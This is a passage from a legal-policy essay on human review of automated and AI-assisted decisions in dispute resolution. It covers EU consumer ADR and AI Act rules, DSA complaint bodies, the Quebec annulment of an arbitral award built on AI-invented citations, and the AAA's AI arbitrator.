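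| Benefit cut | Often severe; arrears may not undo the damage | High volume, but the agency can usually wait | Mostly fixed rules; records help but may be wrong | Changes in income or household; some people never see the letter | Prior approval of every cut, with audits |
| Bail decision | Severe; nobody can give back time in jail | Moderate volume, within hours or days | Discretion; a prediction that no one can check in advance | Work, family and plans, if there is a hearing | A judge decides each case, with audits of the judge and any tool |
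| Content removal | Usually small, but serious if the post is a person's livelihood or urgent news | Very high volume, often within seconds | Written rules that depend on context | Irony, quotation or local meaning; easier to contest with a specific reason | Referral of doubtful posts, fast review on request and audits |
| Arbitral award | Depends on the sum; hard to reverse | Low volume, usually weeks or months | Discretion over facts and law; the arbitrator can check the evidence | Evidence and arguments from both sides | The arbitrator studies the file before approving any draft |
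| Mediator's proposal | Limited while both parties can refuse | Low volume, at the parties' pace | Discretion; there may be no single correct answer | Their own priorities, which only they know | The mediator checks the proposal and each party decides whether to accept |

The design of human review depends on more than the stakes. A credit refusal can harm someone more than a small arbitral award, but an arbitrator has far more time per case than someone reviewing credit refusals. Parking fines and benefit cuts are both decided mostly by applying rules, but only for the fines can human review safely wait until someone complains.

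### Where the criteria conflict

Bail decisions have severe consequences, which is a reason to involve a judge, but the predictions behind them are hard to check, so there is reason to doubt that the judge will improve them. Crootof and colleagues think a human judge might still deserve a central role in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately, because the judge can give reasons and respect the defendant's dignity. This position is coherent, but it accepts more errors for those benefits. A lawmaker who adopts it should not also promise that the judge will make decisions more accurate.

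Benefit cuts can cause severe harm, which favors human review, but their high volume makes it difficult to review each one. An agency can ease this conflict by making its decisions easier to reverse, for example by continuing to pay until a person has reviewed the proposed cut. The state then bears the cost of the delay, including some payments to people who are not entitled to them. Waiting is harder with content removal, because leaving a violent threat online until someone reviews it risks serious harm, and hiding a news report for even a day may make it worthless.

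Discretion also conflicts with equal treatment. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can treat each case on its own merits, but warns that applying it unevenly creates a new injustice. Suppose two consumers have identical claims, but one sends a blurred photograph. The system refers that claim to a caseworker, who phones the repair shop and learns about the cleaning fluid. The system automatically refuses the claim with the sharp photograph. Organisations can also ration human attention by status. Levesque (2024) describes content moderation as rough automated judgements for most people and human review for a select few.

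An aid agency can let its system approve applicants but require a human to sign off on every rejection, because it can decide that a wrong rejection is the worse mistake. An ombudsman settling a dispute between two parties cannot copy this rule, because one party's gain is the other's loss. If the office required a human only when the consumer loses, it would deny the other party the same safeguard. If it treated both parties equally, a human would have to sign off on every case before the decision took effect, because every contested outcome goes against one of them.

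## Rules that extend human review to dispute resolution

EU lawmakers have given either party to a consumer dispute the right to ask a person to review the outcome if software influenced it. The AI Act regulates some of the software that dispute resolution bodies use. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers disputes between users and online platforms about matters such as deleted posts.

### Review on request in consumer disputes

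Directive (EU) 2025/2647 rewrites Article 5 of the European Union's 2013 directive on consumer alternative dispute resolution (ADR). The article applies to ADR entities, which are the dispute resolution bodies on a member state's official list. An entity that uses "automated means" in its decision-making process must tell the parties so in advance, clearly and accessibly. It must also let them ask for one of its own qualified staff to review the outcome, and tell them they have this right.

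How often the right applies depends on what counts as the decision-making process. Recital 21 of the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2013/11/EU* (2025), defines it as actions that influence whether the entity deals with a dispute or what the outcome is, excluding "purely administrative or technical tasks". In the laptop dispute, the definition would cover software that recommends refusing to handle the complaint or attributes the fault to liquid based on the photographs, but not software that acknowledges receipt of the complaint.

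This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because automation only has to influence the outcome. Suppose a caseworker reads the whole file, considers an AI draft and rejects a consumer's claim. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, since a person was meaningfully involved. But the draft influenced the outcome, so the consumer can still ask for a review under the directive. A trader that loses can ask too, even if it is a company, whereas the GDPR protects only natural persons. The right also covers simple rule-based software that is not AI, as the European Commission points out in draft guidelines on the AI Act.

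The directive also gives the consumer a better reviewer than the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, the trader's own employee can review a refusal, whereas the directive requires a reviewer from the ADR entity who is independent, impartial and competent in resolving consumer disputes. However, the directive also provides for ADR entities whose decision-makers are employed or paid by a single trader, which limits this independence. Such an entity may see only the case data that the parties supply.

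Article 5 sets no deadline for requesting a review and does not specify whether the original outcome takes effect in the meantime. It does not expressly give the reviewer the power to change the outcome, although a review would be pointless without that power. It also does not prevent the caseworker who approved the AI draft from reviewing their own decision. The directive sets only minimum standards, so national legislators can fill these gaps, for example by requiring a different caseworker to do the review.

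The directive entered into force on 19 January 2026, according to *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes*, a post on EAPIL's private international law blog. Member states must adopt national laws implementing it by 20 March 2028 and apply them from 20 September 2028. Until then, a consumer generally has this right only if national law already provides it.

The rule may also discourage offices from using software to catch caseworkers' mistakes. An office that uses such software must offer the losing party a review, while an office whose caseworkers decide without software has no such duty under this provision. If a tenth of the losing parties in 10,000 disputes asked for a review, the office using the software would have 1,000 extra files to read. To avoid this work, it might stop using the software or describe it as administrative. A false description would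 be hard to detect because the parties learn about the software from the office itself.

Offering a review does not by itself make full automation lawful. The directive requires ADR entities to comply with the GDPR, so an entity that let software alone issue binding decisions with significant effects on consumers would still need to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22.

### When the AI Act treats a dispute tool as high-risk

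Point 8(a) of Annex III to the AI Act covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts, as well as systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution (ADR). Recital 61 limits the ADR coverage to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. It also states that final decision-making must remain a human activity, but that passage is about judges, and a recital cannot create a duty for arbitrators that the articles do not contain.

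The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains how the Commission interprets these provisions. The guidelines are not binding, and their general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 July, and adoption was planned for the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the details may change.

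On the Commission's reading, a tool can count as assisting a decision-maker even if it doesn't recommend a result. Software that only finds every message mentioning liquid is a search engine and is not high-risk. If it also concludes from those messages that the consumer admitted spilling coffee, it is interpreting evidence and is probably high-risk. The Commission also treats either interpreting facts and law or applying the law as sufficient on its own. The Act joins the two with "and", so the Court could disagree.

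A tool can still be high-risk if a human checks its output. The draft treats a system that recommends whether a court should admit a case as high-risk even if court staff review the recommendation. Software that drafts decisions in small claims is also high-risk, with no exemption. A tool that drafts a ruling in a dispute over a €600 laptop would closely resemble that software.

The timing of the tool's use matters more. Suppose a judge drafts a judgment, and software then compares the draft with the case file and lists factual points the draft does not address. The Commission would exempt this software because it improves work a human has already completed, provided it does not suggest how to resolve those points. At the ombudsman's office, such a tool could tell the caseworker that the draft does not mention the repair shop's sentence about a cleaning product. To stay exempt, it could not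 propose how much weight the sentence deserves. The exemption gives developers a reason to build tools for caseworkers who have already reached a view, and having reviewers decide first is the best-supported remedy for over-reliance on AI.

The Commission's examples concern courts, but it also applies them to ADR. The table compares these examples with the directive's right to a review, which applies whether or not the tool is high-risk.

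| Tool at an ombudsman's office | High-risk under the draft guidelines, if outcomes have legal effects? | Right to a review under the consumer directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes a telephone call | No | Probably not |
| Finds every mention of liquid in the file | No, if it draws no conclusions | Probably not |
| Sorts complaints by type of contract | Usually exempt as a narrow or preparatory task | Only if the sorting influences which complaints the office accepts or how it decides them |
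| Recommends whether to accept a complaint | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Checks a caseworker's finished draft for missing points | Exempt, if it suggests no answers | Probably, if the caseworker changes the draft as a result |

Point 8(a) does not cover the parties' own tools. A trader can use AI to write its defence, and the consumer can use AI to reply, without either system becoming high-risk.

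High-risk tools must meet the oversight duties in Article 14 from 2 December 2027, but neither the consumer nor the trader can use that article to demand a review.

### Where the AI Act stops

The Commission's clearest example of a procedure with legal effects is arbitration, because awards generally bind the parties and courts enforce them like judgments. Under the draft guidelines, point 8(a) does not cover software used in procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation.

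For ombudsmen, the Commission considers it enough if the outcome can bind one party, such as the trader. The same drafting software would therefore be high-risk in an office whose decisions bind traders, but not in one that only makes recommendations. Some offices do both. Since classification depends on the provider's intended use, a company selling to both kinds of office would have to meet the high-risk requirements or exclude binding procedures from that use.

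Settlements are harder to classify. If the consumer and the trader agree in mediation that the trader will pay €400, they have made a contract, which has legal effects in the ordinary sense. The Commission seems to use "legal effects" more narrowly, such as for effects that the procedure imposes or that a party can enforce like a judgment.

The EU's 2008 directive on mediation allows the parties to ask a court to make their settlement enforceable. If they do and the trader doesn't pay, the consumer can enforce payment of the €400 without first suing for it. The draft mentions this possibility but does not settle whether the mediator's software would then count as high-risk. It could, because recital 61 concerns effects on the parties, and the settlement now has the same effect as a judgment. But the mediation itself produced only a voluntary agreement, and the parties separately chose to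 have a court make it enforceable.

The better argument for leaving the software out is that a provider has to classify its system before anyone uses it, and cannot know which settlements the parties will later take to court. If one enforceable settlement were enough to make a tool high-risk, nearly every tool that assesses claims for mediators would qualify. The final guidelines could avoid this by covering only tools intended for services that routinely turn settlements into enforceable orders. Even then, a tool would be high-risk only if it helped interpret facts or law, so software that only collects each side's preferences probably would not qualify.

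If the software's assessment for the mediator rates the claim as weak because liquid damaged the port, the consumer may accept €100 without learning about the cleaning product. This weakens the argument for exempting voluntary outcomes, which is that a party who distrusts the software can refuse to settle.

The consumer directive partly fills this gap because it also applies to procedures that only bring the parties together. However, its remedy does not suit mediation well, because the outcome is a contract between the parties that a reviewer at the mediation body cannot normally rewrite. A review would help more before the parties sign, when the mediator can still correct a misleading assessment.

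### Complaints about online platforms

When a social media company deletes a post or suspends an account, the user's complaint falls under the DSA instead of the consumer ADR directive. Article 20 requires online platforms, apart from most small ones, to have an internal complaint system. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions solely by automated means.

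Article 20(6) requires human involvement in every complaint, without a further request from the user. But a person who supervises a decision may do much less than one who makes it. The European Commission reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions internally and that platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, about 50 million. Spending even one minute on each appeal would take 2.75 million hours, so close study of each one is unlikely. The complaint system changes many decisions, but these figures do not show whether people or software reversed them.

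A user can also take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21, without first complaining to the platform. National regulators certify these bodies, whose decisions are not binding. Article 21 has no human oversight requirement like the one in Article 20(6), though regulators assume that people decide the cases. In its guidance *Article 21 Out of Court Dispute Settlement* (2024), the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, cites a recital under which the natural persons who make the decisions must be independent and impartial. Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission tells users in *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act* that the bodies "ensure human oversight".

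Experience with these bodies suggests that missing content limits human review more than a shortage of reviewers does. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, and it made 10,285 decisions. In 2,907 of these, its staff reviewed the disputed content, and they disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. In the other 7,378, the centre decided for the user by default, generally because the platform had not supplied the content.

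Users won 88 per cent of the time if default decisions count as wins, but in 72 per cent of all decisions, nobody at the centre had assessed the platform's decision on its merits. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. The centre had more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but it obtained the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It overturned only 35 per cent of those suspensions. These cases are few and may be unrepresentative, but they suggest that many users who won by default would have lost if the centre had reviewed the merits.

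A careful human review has little effect if the organisation that made the original decision can ignore it, so a user who wins may still not get the account back. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that at User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, TikTok users got what they had asked for in 69 per cent of cases, while users of Meta's platforms did so in less than 7 per cent. The writers work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's growth, but their data include results that make it look weak.

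### Court rules in Brazil and India

Brazil and India have focused on courts and place the main responsibility on the judge. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution allows judges to use generative AI for support, but they must check its output and remain fully responsible for their decisions. It also prohibits courts from using systems whose results a human cannot review.

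Brazil gives more weight than the EU to the judge's supervision when classifying AI tools by risk. Under Resolution 615, a tool that drafts supporting text can be low-risk if the judge supervises it and settles the final version. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, software that drafts a judgment is high-risk however carefully the judge checks the draft. Brazil's approach burdens developers less, but it relies more on judges noticing mistakes.

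India's Supreme Court published 57 draft regulations for AI in courts on 3 June 2026. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, by the Indian lawyers Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma, describes them as the most detailed attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited uses of AI. Under the draft, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", and accountability rests entirely on the human decision-maker.

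A month later, the same court showed why such a principle may not be enough. On 2 July it criticised the National Company Law Tribunal and its appeal tribunal for treating material invented by AI as precedent. Both tribunals had human members, so a rule that merely required a human decision-maker would not have prevented the error unless someone also looked up the cited case.

Neither country's rules are written for private arbitrators or mediators, and Singh and Sharma argue that arbitration should not copy the Indian draft wholesale. The draft can treat the judge, the registry and the court's software as one institution. But in arbitration, the lawyers, the arbitrators and the administering institution use AI for different reasons and owe different duties. If the institution uses software to summarise the laptop file before the arbitrator receives it, a rule that binds only the arbitrator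 would not cover the summary, even though the summary could determine what the arbitrator notices.

### The €600 claim in four procedures

If the consumer lives in the EU and bought the laptop through an online marketplace, the duties of human review depend on where the consumer takes the claim.

| Procedure | Duty of human review | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform about the refund | Under the GDPR, a person must reconsider a solely automated refusal on request, if the refusal is significant and the contract or consent exception applies | Now |
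| Mediation by a listed ADR entity | Either party can ask for a review if software influenced the outcome; the AI Act usually does not apply | From 20 September 2028 |
| Ombudsman on the official list | The same right to a review; if the outcome can bind the trader, people must also be able to oversee high-risk software | Review from 20 September 2028; oversight from 2 December 2027 |
| Arbitration | People must be able to oversee high-risk software; if a listed ADR entity runs the arbitration, either party can also ask for a review | Oversight from 2 December 2027; review from 20 September 2028 |

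The DSA does not guarantee human supervision of the decision on a complaint about the refused €600 refund. Coimisiún na Meán's *Out of Court Dispute Settlement Bodies* (2024) describes the disputes covered by the DSA as those about a platform's decision that a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms. If the marketplace had deleted the consumer's angry review of the laptop, qualified staff would have to supervise the decision on the consumer's complaint.

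In mediation, the consumer's strongest protection is still the power to say no. If the outcome at the ombudsman's office can bind the trader, the consumer could rely on both the AI Act and the directive. The AI Act would require the software to let the caseworker reject its draft, and the directive would let the consumer ask for a review if the caseworker accepted it. If the office only makes recommendations, the consumer still has the right to a review, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk software do not apply.

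The two instruments are harder to reconcile in arbitration. An award is supposed to be final and made by the arbitrator the parties appointed, yet the directive lets either party ask a person from the ADR entity to review the outcome. An institution could reduce this conflict by offering the review while the award is still a draft and having the arbitrator carry it out. It is also uncertain whether the AI Act covers an arbitrator whom the parties appoint without an institution, because Recital 61 refers to ADR bodies and the Commission's examples are institutions and other organisations.

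The directive excludes disputes between traders, so if a small design studio had bought the laptop for its business, it would have no right under the directive to a review in any of these procedures. Member states may choose to open their consumer schemes to very small businesses.

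## Arbitration and the duty to decide in person

The parties to an arbitration agree to accept the decision of a particular person, whom they choose themselves or let an institution choose. A colleague therefore can't take over from an arbitrator who falls ill, as one could for a caseworker at an ombudsman's office. Nor may the arbitrator hand the decision to someone or something else. This non-delegation rule is much older than AI, and lawyers used to argue about it mainly in connection with the secretaries who help arbitrators with their files.

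Non-delegation concerns who makes the decision in the first place, which distinguishes it from the human review in data protection law. Suppose software issued an award refusing the consumer €600, and a careful employee of the arbitration institution then reviewed it at the consumer's request. That could satisfy the GDPR's requirement of human intervention, but not non-delegation, because neither the software nor the employee is the arbitrator. Non-delegation also doesn't guarantee a correct decision. An arbitrator who studies the whole file but misunderstands consumer law has complied with the duty, and the consumer usually can't appeal against the mistake.

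### Why an arbitrator may not delegate

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court applied this duty to AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. Justice Martin Sheehan gave several reasons why the arbitrator the parties chose must also write the decision.

One reason arbitrators have a duty to decide in person is that the parties can choose them. Parties can pick an arbitrator for expertise, experience and availability, which they can't do with a judge, so they are entitled to expect a decision from that person.

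Writing also tests a decision. Sheehan cites an appeal court's observation that decision-makers often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who thinks a claim came too late, but can't write a convincing paragraph explaining why, has a reason to think again. If software produces the paragraph in seconds, the arbitrator loses that warning, and automation bias makes the arbitrator less likely to look for the flaw.

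Arbitrators in Quebec must also keep their deliberations secret. The province's Court of Appeal has interpreted this to bar arbitrators from communicating with third parties about a case once they have begun to consider the decision, so that the award reflects the arbitrator's opinion alone. Sheehan added that an AI tool may store confidential information and disclose it to other users. An institution can prevent this by buying a system that keeps its files separate, but the arbitrator would still be getting an outside opinion on the case.

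The duty to decide in person still allows arbitrators to use research assistants, clerks and translators, consult colleagues and refer to the notes of the parties' lawyers, as long as they remain responsible for writing the reasons. The duty applies to help from people as well as machines, so an arbitrator who went on holiday and left a clerk to write the whole award would also breach it.

### The award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*

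The dispute concerned Centre de Santé Osman, which provides adult care under contracts with a public health body in Montreal, now part of Santé Québec. Osman claimed about C$1,225,000 for 23 months in which it had beds available but received no payment. Its contract allowed 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. The health body confirmed its refusal in November 2021, but ARIHQ, the association that represents such care providers, sent the notice only in August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing on whether the notice was too late, and dismissed the claim in August 2025.

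To show that such deadlines are valid, the award relied on an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. None of these existed. The article could not be found, the case numbers led to unrelated decisions, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that there was no such award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes every legal citation in the award as hallucinated. This is a slight overstatement, because the court made no such finding about the cases cited in the summary of the parties' positions. But the arbitrator's own reasoning cited no legal sources other than the nonexistent ones.

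Courts in Quebec can set aside an award only on a short list of grounds. The list does not include errors of law or, as Santé Québec pointed out, the use of AI. ARIHQ and Osman therefore relied on two of the listed grounds. They first argued that the result violated public policy, because Quebec law forbids contracts to change the legal time limits for bringing claims. Sheehan rejected this argument because the Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days, which made the arbitrator's conclusion at least defensible.

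The challenge succeeded on the other ground, that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had agreed that a person they chose would decide. Since every authority behind the reasoning was fictitious, Sheehan found it more likely than not that the arbitrator had delegated the decision and failed to check the outcome. No expert had testified that the award came from an AI tool, but a civil court does not need certainty.

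A court will set aside an award only if the breach of procedure is serious, so Sheehan also considered how much this breach had damaged the process and affected the result. The invented cases were central to the award, and a party could reasonably believe that a closer look at them would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Sheehan set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

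The court annulled the award even though it had just found the result acceptable. This makes sense if the duty concerns who decides, because Osman and ARIHQ had agreed to accept a person's judgement and had not received it. But Santé Québec, which had won, now has to argue the case again because of something the arbitrator did.

Sheehan does not mean that every award must be set aside if it contains a wrong reference or the arbitrator drafted it with AI. The result could be different if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a less important issue. Sheehan also left open what would happen in an ordinary appeal or a review for reasonableness, where a court might uphold a decision despite the breach if the decision contained no errors. A court asked to set aside an arbitral award has less freedom to uphold it on that basis, because it may not review the merits.

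### An AI draft without mistakes

The invented citations exposed the problem in *ARIHQ*. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI without such glaring errors.

If the software had cited the real 120-day case and the arbitrator had signed the draft without reading it, Sheehan's reasons against delegation would have applied just as strongly, but Osman would probably not have noticed. Even with proof of the breach, Osman would have struggled to show that it affected the result, because a careful arbitrator might well have reached the same one. The secrecy of deliberations is a reason not to consult a chatbot, but it also makes it difficult for a party to find out whether the arbitrator did.

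False citations are also imperfect evidence that an arbitrator delegated the decision. An arbitrator could decide alone and then ask a chatbot for supporting cases. The footnotes would look the same, even though the arbitrator had delegated only the research. The distinction may not have mattered in *ARIHQ*, since relying on five authorities without looking up any of them is a serious failure either way. It would matter if a court treated a single false footnote as proof that software had decided the case.

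The evidence was much weaker in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, an American case that a customer of the video game company Valve brought after losing an arbitration. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* describes the allegations. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas and New Year holidays. The award referred to matters allegedly outside the record, such as the gaming platform Roblox and cloud partnerships between Sony and Microsoft. The arbitrator had also mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

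LaPaglia's lawyers also asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the award, and it answered that an AI probably had. This is very weak evidence, because chatbots can't reliably tell. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) considers the claim doubtful partly for this reason. The facts from outside the record are more troubling, but the arbitrator could have got them from general knowledge or a web search. It is also possible to write 29 pages in 15 days by working through the holidays.

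A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 without ruling on the merits. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the court lacked jurisdiction because the petition raised no question of federal law and the sum in dispute was below $75,000. The case is therefore not a precedent on whether an arbitrator may use ChatGPT.

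LaPaglia might have had trouble overturning the award even with better evidence. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, courts can overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or was biased, but they generally cannot examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a hallucinated citation alone probably would not be enough to overturn an award. An American court might therefore have upheld the award in *ARIHQ*.

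The arbitrator's own records would be better evidence than guesses about writing style. An arbitrator could write a dated note of a provisional view before opening any AI draft, and a court could examine it in private if a party had good grounds for suspicion. Arbitrators could also tell the parties at the start which tools they intend to use. The parties would then know what to ask about, although disclosure would not prove that the arbitrator had read a draft properly.

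### Fixed logic and language models

Sheehan's list of the risks of AI describes the technology in two inconsistent ways. In one, computer programs are too rigid for discretionary decisions because they follow a programmed logic designed to produce a predetermined result. In the other, AI works statistically and reproduces whatever seems most likely in the context.

The first description suits rule-based software like RAND's settlement system. It does not suit a language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next and can give two different answers to the same question. The award in *ARIHQ* is itself a counterexample. Nobody programmed a tool to invent a 2011 judgment called *Groleau v. Yellow Pages Group Co.*

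A language model also doesn't need a programmer to foresee every circumstance. If a care provider missed a deadline because its director was in hospital, the model can discuss whether that should matter, even if no rule mentions hospitals. Its answer may not be wise or fair, but rigidity is a poor reason for excluding language models from discretionary decisions. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* goes further than the court and calls AI inherently incapable of exercising discretion, without explaining why.

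An almost opposite worry about language models is that their answers may vary with small changes in wording. They may also favour whatever is typical, which is bad for a party with an unusual case. Researchers can test for both problems, and developers may reduce them.

The outcome in *ARIHQ* does not depend on the mistaken description. The parties' choice of arbitrator, the discipline that writing reasons imposes and the secrecy of deliberations would all be reasons against using even a flawless machine or a brilliant human ghostwriter. But the first reason depends on what the parties agreed to, and parties can agree to something else.

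### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit arbitration provider, now invites parties to agree in advance to an AI draft. On 3 November 2025, the AAA and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided without hearing witnesses.

Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra work on a roof, and the main contractor refuses to pay because there was no written change order. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) and the description in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the case would proceed roughly as follows:

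1. Both companies agree to use the system, either in their contract or after the dispute arises. If the contractor refuses but the contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes to the ordinary procedure.
2. The subcontractor pays $2,500 and files the claim. The contractor has ten business days to respond. The subcontractor then has ten to submit evidence and arguments, the contractor ten to answer them and the subcontractor ten more to reply.
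3. The AI system summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and then the case as a whole, with a timeline and a list of key issues. Both companies can correct or comment on these summaries.
4. The AI system selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. Either company can object, for example because of bias.
5. The system summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
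6. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.
7. The arbitrator signs the award, normally within five business days after the parties' time for comments ends. The companies can then ask for corrections of clerical or calculation errors, but not for a different decision.

This procedure avoids the defect in *ARIHQ*, where the arbitrator departed from what the parties had agreed. Here the parties agreed to the use of an AI draft. The subcontractor could still object if the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, because the rules also provide for human review.

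The AAA describes the role of the software inconsistently. It says on its website that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own". Under its rules, however, the parties consent to have the AI arbitrator "make a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews, validates and finalises. If the human approves that decision unchanged, the software seems to have decided the whole outcome. The human can still block an award, since none takes effect without a signature.

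The best safeguard in the procedure is probably the parties' check of the summaries. If the contractor's site manager emailed "go ahead, we'll sort out the paperwork later" and the AI summary omits it, the subcontractor will surely notice. The arbitrator also gets involved before a draft exists, and so has more influence over the reasoning than if they had received a finished document. But the parties never see the AI system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the system includes the email in its summary and then gives it no weight, the subcontractor has no chance to respond before the award is final.

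One of the main reasons arbitrators should not delegate their decisions is that the parties chose them. That reason is weaker in this procedure because the AI system picks the person who will check its work. Institutions often appoint arbitrators in ordinary cases, and the AAA could reasonably regard choosing from a list as an administrative task, but the companies have still chosen a procedure more than a person.

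It may also be hard to find out what the arbitrator did. Each party promises not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff as witnesses in any related lawsuit. A party can request documents from the platform, except those the AAA considers privileged or confidential. A system like this could record every change the arbitrator made to the draft, which would be far better evidence than anyone had in *LaPaglia*. The AAA could at least publish how often its arbitrators change the draft's result, without revealing anything about individual cases.

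### The AAA's claims about training and savings

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that it trained its AI arbitrator on its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The law firm Hahn Loeser reports the AAA's figure of more than 1,500 awards in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, and asks which cases these were and who won them. If main contractors had won most of the past disputes over missing change orders, the system might favour them in future ones, even where the evidence was different.

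The AAA also claims that the system resolves cases 20 to 25 per cent faster and 35 to 45 per cent more cheaply, but its figures have varied. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm, cited projected savings of 20 to 35 per cent in time and 30 to 50 per cent in cost. In Bloomberg Government, the AAA estimated that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40 to 50 per cent.

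The AAA calls the 20 to 25 per cent figure an early result. But according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA does not say how many cases its figures come from, so it is safer to treat them as forecasts.

The rules give some reason to doubt the shortest times. If both companies in the roof dispute use every day allowed, the response, the three submissions and the award take 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time for commenting on the summaries. Forty of those days are for the parties to write and gather evidence, and using an AI arbitrator does not shorten them. A case could finish in 30 days only if the parties filed early.

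The cost savings also depend on the arbitrator spending little time on the case. The $2,500 fee covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay. If the arbitrator charged $500 an hour, even the whole fee would cover only five hours. That may be enough time to read a short file about a roof, but not a box of technical reports.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) had promised to extend the system to other industries and larger claims in 2026. In March, its *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* still described the original scope, with an expansion expected later in the year. The AAA has also added the Resolution Simulator, which uses one side's documents to predict how an arbitrator might decide. Its predictions are not binding, so non-delegation is not an issue.

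According to Bloomberg Government, the American Arbitration Association expects to extend its AI procedure to consumer and employment disputes eventually. It would have to lower its fee for small claims, since the present fee is several times the value of a laptop. A consumer's consent would also mean less if the trader put the AI procedure in its standard terms.

### Guidelines and a new Californian law

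Arbitrators who use AI outside such a scheme have mostly had professional guidelines to rely on. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* mentions several, including those of SVAMC and the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb). These guidelines bind an arbitrator only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them.

SVAMC's 2024 guidelines forbid arbitrators from delegating any part of their personal mandate to an AI tool, especially the decision. AI may not replace their analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. They may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment. If a tool cannot cite verifiable sources, arbitrators must not assume that such sources exist. The arbitrator in *ARIHQ* would have avoided the problem by following this rule.

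Ciarb's 2025 guideline accepts that AI can make arbitration faster and better, and encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about using it. But arbitrators remain responsible for the whole award. The guideline tells them not to give up their decision-making powers, and to avoid handing legal research, legal analysis or the interpretation of facts to AI if this could influence the decision.

Both guidelines clearly allow an arbitrator to use software to transcribe a hearing or put exhibits in order. The AAA's procedure is harder to reconcile with them, because its system interprets the evidence and applies the law before the human decides. One could answer that the parties have consented and that the arbitrator still analyzes the case independently, but there is no evidence yet on whether arbitrators do this in practice.

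California made part of this guidance law when its governor signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026. Such laws normally take effect on the following 1 January. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Its rule on information from outside the record closely resembles SVAMC's.

Earlier drafts followed the guidelines more closely. The version quoted in the Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* added that AI must not replace the arbitrator's independent analysis. Another passage, in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574*, made the arbitrator responsible for all aspects of the award. Legislators removed both provisions, although GovBuddy's summary of the law still mentions the arbitrator's full responsibility.

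The law may prevent the AAA from offering its AI arbitrator in California. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 Proposes AI Regulations* (2026) concluded early in the year that arbitrations in California could not use the AI arbitrator if the bill passed unamended, and the ban on delegation has since stayed in place. The Daily Journal expected the system to become "virtually unusable" in the state. A California Assembly committee recorded the AAA's opposition to the bill.

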